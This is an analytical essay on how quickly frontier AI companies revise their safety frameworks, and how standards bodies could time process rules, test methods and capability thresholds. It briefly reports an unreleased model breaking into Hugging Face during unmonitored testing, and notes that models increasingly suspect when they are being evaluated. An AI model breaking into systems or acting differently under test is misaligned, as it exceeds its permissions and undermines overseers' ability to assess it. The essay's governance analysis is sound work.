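Anthropic's average is low because it made four small revisions between April and July 2026. One of them mainly gave the trust that helps oversee the company a say in choosing outside reviewers. The companies' intervals are closer if we count only major versions. Anthropic went 13 months and then 16 between major versions, OpenAI went 16, and Google DeepMind went about nine and then eight.

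OpenAI's long interval doesn't mean its text stayed sound. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company decided in August 2026 to rewrite the framework, most of which still dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities and so had not been monitoring it. Within weeks the company required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, whereas a PAS ballot alone takes eight weeks. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. In late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

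A document can also be revised often without having gone out of date. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. A committee writing for every developer would not have had to make the same change, because the argument was about competition between developers.

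### Which parts changed

Anthropic revised its capability thresholds in at least five of the eight updates, not counting the full rewrite of February 2026. It had particular trouble with the threshold for AI that automates AI research. It added this threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, clarified it in April 2026 and revised it again that July.

Part of this threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic replied that it meant progress. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of nine times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times, while doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less.

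In the July revision, Anthropic addressed another ambiguity by deciding that a developer has not crossed the threshold if AI tools only make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A committee that had copied the 2024 wording would have published a definition that Anthropic could not yet apply.

Test methods lasted somewhat longer. Anthropic's 2023 policy required staff to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities, keep a sixfold buffer between the current model and a dangerous one, and repeat the tests every three months. Anthropic dropped all three rules after 13 months. The three-month rule had led teams to favour frequent tests over better ones, and one round finished three days late because staff were improving it. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, or until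 a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

This change meets the test for learning because the clause, the experience and the revised text are all on record. However, the evidence comes from the company that had to do the testing, and the new rule also meant less work for that company.

A better method can also replace an older one. In February 2026 Anthropic relied partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways around a model's safeguards. It aimed to build an internal method that worked at least as well against its filters for chemical and biological weapons, but had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October. A specification that had named bug bounties as the best method in February would have been out of date, at least for this company, in less than eight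 months.

Companies don't always revise their safety frameworks in the same direction. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eleven months later Google DeepMind added measures against insiders, including background checks and dedicated risk teams, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI. The two standards cover different models and threats, so both companies may have been right. But a committee couldn't have identified settled practice by copying the newest framework.

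The procedures changed least. GovAI notes that the first four versions of Anthropic's policy all kept the duties to appoint a responsible officer and to update the policy regularly, and the 2026 policy still provides for both. I would guess that provisions on process stay valid for about 36 months, test methods for about 12, and numerical thresholds for six at most. These are rough figures based on three companies, and 36 months could be too low, since none of the frameworks is much older than that.

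### How a benchmark wears out

Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported. Tool use makes the two scores hard to compare exactly, but the best score rose by about three percentage points a month.

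Imagine a specification from early 2025 that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 25%. At first it would have applied to no model at all. By late 2026 it would have covered the leading models and probably many weaker ones, so it would no longer have helped anyone decide which needed the most attention. (The exam doesn't measure dangerous abilities, so this is only an analogy for a test that does.)

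A benchmark also distinguishes models less reliably as their scores approach 100%. On a test of 1,000 questions, if one model scores 70% and another makes half as many errors, the second scores 85%. That gap is about eight times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so it is almost certainly real. If the first model scores 98% and the second again makes half as many errors, the second scores 99%. This gap is less than twice its standard error and could plausibly be luck.

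Harder questions can restore the spread in scores, but they can't fix the problem that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

### How much life is left at publication

A provision's useful life is the time it stays valid minus its age at publication. The 2026 ISO/IEC Directives set a time limit for each step from the enquiry draft onwards.

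| Step | Limit in weeks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| National bodies vote on the enquiry draft | 12 | 12 |
| The committee prepares the final text | 16 | 28 |
| ISO or IEC circulates it | 12 | 40 |
| National bodies vote on the final draft | 6 | 46 |
| ISO or IEC publishes the standard | 6 | 52 |

The committee can make technical changes while it prepares the final text, but not afterwards. If every step takes as long as the rules allow, a provision is 24 weeks old at publication if the committee updates it at the last opportunity, and at least 52 weeks old if the committee leaves it unchanged.

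A PAS needs only an eight-week ballot. The clause on PAS sets no deadline for publishing it afterwards, but if ISO or IEC took six weeks, as for a full standard, its content would be 14 weeks old at publication. For a TS, the committee has up to 16 more weeks after the ballot to submit the text, so the content could be up to 30 weeks old. The next table converts these ages into months and subtracts them from the three periods of validity.

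| Document | Age at publication | Left if valid for 6 months | Left if valid for 12 months | Left if valid for 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full standard, provision unchanged since the enquiry draft | 12.0 | None | None | 24.0 |
| Full standard, provision updated in the final text | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 30.5 |
| TS | 6.9 | None | 5.1 | 29.1 |
| PAS | 3.2 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32.8 |

If content stays valid for 36 months, the type of document makes little difference, and even the slowest to publish leaves two years of use. A test method that stays valid for 12 months could go out of date on the day a full standard containing it is published. If content stays valid for only six months, even a PAS leaves less than three months of use, so a company that needed three months to implement it would finish just after the content went out of date.

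A TS does surprisingly badly here because the committee can't make technical changes after the ballot without holding another one. If the committee submits the text immediately after the ballot, a TS is then as quick as a PAS.

The real figures could be better or worse than those in the table. Committees can finish early. EN 18286, the EU's standard on quality management for AI, took about eight and a half months from the start of its enquiry to adoption, under similar European rules. But the table excludes drafting time. CEN and CENELEC take about 24 months on average to produce a TS, so a test method that the committee settled halfway through would be a year old at publication.

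A company publishing on its own has the same problem on a smaller scale. Since July 2026, Anthropic's risk reports have described its models and activities as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Standards bodies could do something similar with little effort. If a committee printed the date it last checked each part of a specification, users could see how old the content was without knowing anything about ballots.

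### A possible timetable

To keep a valid text in force, a committee has to replace or confirm it before its useful life ends. That means about every 24 months for process provisions in a full standard and about every nine months for test methods in a PAS. If thresholds were also in a PAS, the committee would need a new edition every 2.8 months. That would be about 13 editions over three years, with ballots open two-thirds of the time, so numerical thresholds need to be published somewhere other than a PAS.

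| Content | Possible document | Renew or replace | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process: responsibilities, records, incident forms | TS for the first edition, then a full standard | Every 24 months | It stays in force until the committee decides |
| Test methods and the reporting of results | PAS | Every 9 months | Developers may use it, but must explain why the tests still work |
| Numerical thresholds and named benchmarks | A public register outside the ballot system | Every 5 months, and after a serious incident | The number lapses, and each developer must justify its own |

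The five-month figure depends on the register's keepers publishing within 30 days of checking a number, as Anthropic does with its reports. A government safety institute could keep the register, or ISO and IEC could use a maintenance agency, a small body that looks after a document needing frequent changes. The committee has to request one early enough for the management board to decide before the document is published, and the agency can make changes without the usual votes only if the board specifically authorises it to.

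Other rules have smaller effects. A committee may start revising a text once the current project reaches the enquiry stage, so work on two editions can overlap. Time spent comparing results between laboratories doesn't count towards the 36-month limit on a project, so the limit isn't a reason to skip a trial of the test methods. But a stability date specifies only a calendar year, so a committee that wants a nine-month review has to schedule it separately.

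Separate documents can contradict each other. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices match legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The GovAI member who reviewed Google's framework thought such a separation unnecessary, but it still seems worthwhile for a standards body, provided that the process document states which text takes priority.

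### Too few experts

The timetable would need a steady supply of people who understand both frontier models and standards. METR lists only 12 developers with published frontier safety policies, so few people have applied one. A newcomer to standards work may need 18 months or more to settle in, and a committee on this schedule would publish two editions of the test methods in that time. Anthropic's experience with three-month testing also suggests that a tight schedule can leave less time to improve the work.

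ISO and IEC can let a project start with experts from fewer than the usual four or five countries if the knowledge exists in only a few places. This makes the work possible but leaves fewer people to do it. It is better to keep the documents that date quickly short and confirm whatever still works. If the experts can't manage that, the committee should publish the process document and leave test methods to the safety institutes, which have to update their own tests anyway.

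### The cost to small firms

If adapting to a new edition takes 20 working days and four editions of the test methods come out in three years, a firm would spend 80 working days adapting. That is about 1.2% of a ten-person firm's working time over that period, and a negligible share for a company with 5,000 employees.

It would be better to limit the duties to developers whose models could cause severe harm than to let small firms use the old edition for another year. The old edition's content would by then be well past its 12 months, and the firms would be paying to run tests that no longer gave them much useful information. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and suggests that one risk analysis could cover a whole category of models. A small company that builds a product on someone else's frontier model would then need the developer's results, but wouldn't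 have to repeat the tests.

That doesn't help small testing laboratories, which would have to keep up with every edition. They could charge customers for the work, but some would probably leave the market. Developers would then have fewer independent testers to choose from.

### Capture by the fastest participants

Short deadlines favour organisations with full-time standards staff. At the weekly hours that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described, a specialist at a large technology company could spend 640 hours on an eight-week ballot, while a civil society expert could spend 40. Large companies also know which tests their models pass, and a PAS needs only a simple majority to be approved.

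A committee could let changes that tighten a requirement go through on the normal schedule, but hold a longer consultation on changes that loosen one. For this to work, it would have to publish the reason and the evidence for each change, much as Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for many of its revisions. Anthropic's procedure would not be enough by itself, because the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no chance to object first. People could also disagree about which changes loosen a requirement. For example, in 2024 Anthropic replaced a fixed test with a duty to argue that a model is safe, which might be either a tightening or a loosening.

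I don't think these measures fully answer the objection. A campaign group with one part-time expert can read a changelog, but it can't rerun the tests behind it. This is another reason to give the register of thresholds to a public body with its own testers. The thresholds determine which models need stronger safeguards, and the companies that send the most people to the meetings have the most to gain from setting them high.
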